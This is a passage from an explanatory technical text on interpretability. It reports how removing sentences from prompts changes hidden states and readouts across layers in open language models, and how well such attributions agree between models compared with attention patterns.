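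In five Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, removing a sentence changed the state at the prediction position within the first tenth of the layers. The difference reached about its full size there and stayed that size in later layers. Its effect on the readout was about 0.05 to 0.1 for the first half of the model, then grew by a factor of 10 to 100 in the last 30 percent. Nearly all of this growth came from an increase in the cosine between the difference and the readout direction. Normalisation can also let a change perpendicular to the readout direction affect the score, because it rescales the whole state, but in the last layer this effect was 6 to 16 percent of the direct effect.

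The values at intermediate layers are early readouts, so they show when the effect of a sentence becomes visible to the output step, which can be long after the sentence starts to matter. A tuned lens gave similar results in a small check on 100 prompts, so the choice of lens is probably not the whole reason for the late rise.

A change can also fade before it reaches the output. In a vision transformer, *From Edges to Depth* (2026) swapped only the direction in the hidden state that best predicts how far away things in the scene are. A swap at layer 1 kept 12 percent of its effect one layer later and 0.6 percent at layer 12. A swap at layer 8 kept 76 percent one layer later and 18 percent at layer 12. Later layers seem to recompute these distances from the rest of the state, which still describes the original image.

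### Comparing removals across models

Chlenski and colleagues' main interest was whether one model can stand in for another that outsiders can't open. They compared models in pairs, using r², the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for. For the five open models, they did this at every depth, on 2,105 removed sentences:

| Depth | Agreement on the size of the change | Agreement on the effect on the readout |
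|---|---|---|
| First 55 percent | Mostly 0.65 to 0.85 | At most about 0.08 |
| 55 to 70 percent | Mostly 0.65 to 0.85 | Rises sharply |
| Last layer | 0.51 | 0.40 |

In early layers, the sentences that disturb the state most are similar across models, but the sentences that push the readout towards "true" are almost entirely different. Replacing v with a random direction gave an agreement of 0.11 at the last layer, so roughly a quarter of the final 0.40 is unrelated to the answer. Attributions from readouts in the first half of the layers are therefore close to useless for learning about a closed model by studying an open one.

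Agreement between models' attention patterns is especially misleading. Averaged over all heads and layers, two open models' attention to the sentences of a prompt correlated with a median r² of 0.904. But one model's attention accounted for almost none of the variation in the effects of removing sentences from another model's prompt, with a median r² of 0.005. Attention rollout did no better, at 0.003.

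Part of this gap arises because the models differ in which sentences matter. The effects of removing sentences in one open model predicted the effects in another with a median r² of only 0.399. That is still about 80 times the figure for attention, and measuring it doesn't require access to hidden states.
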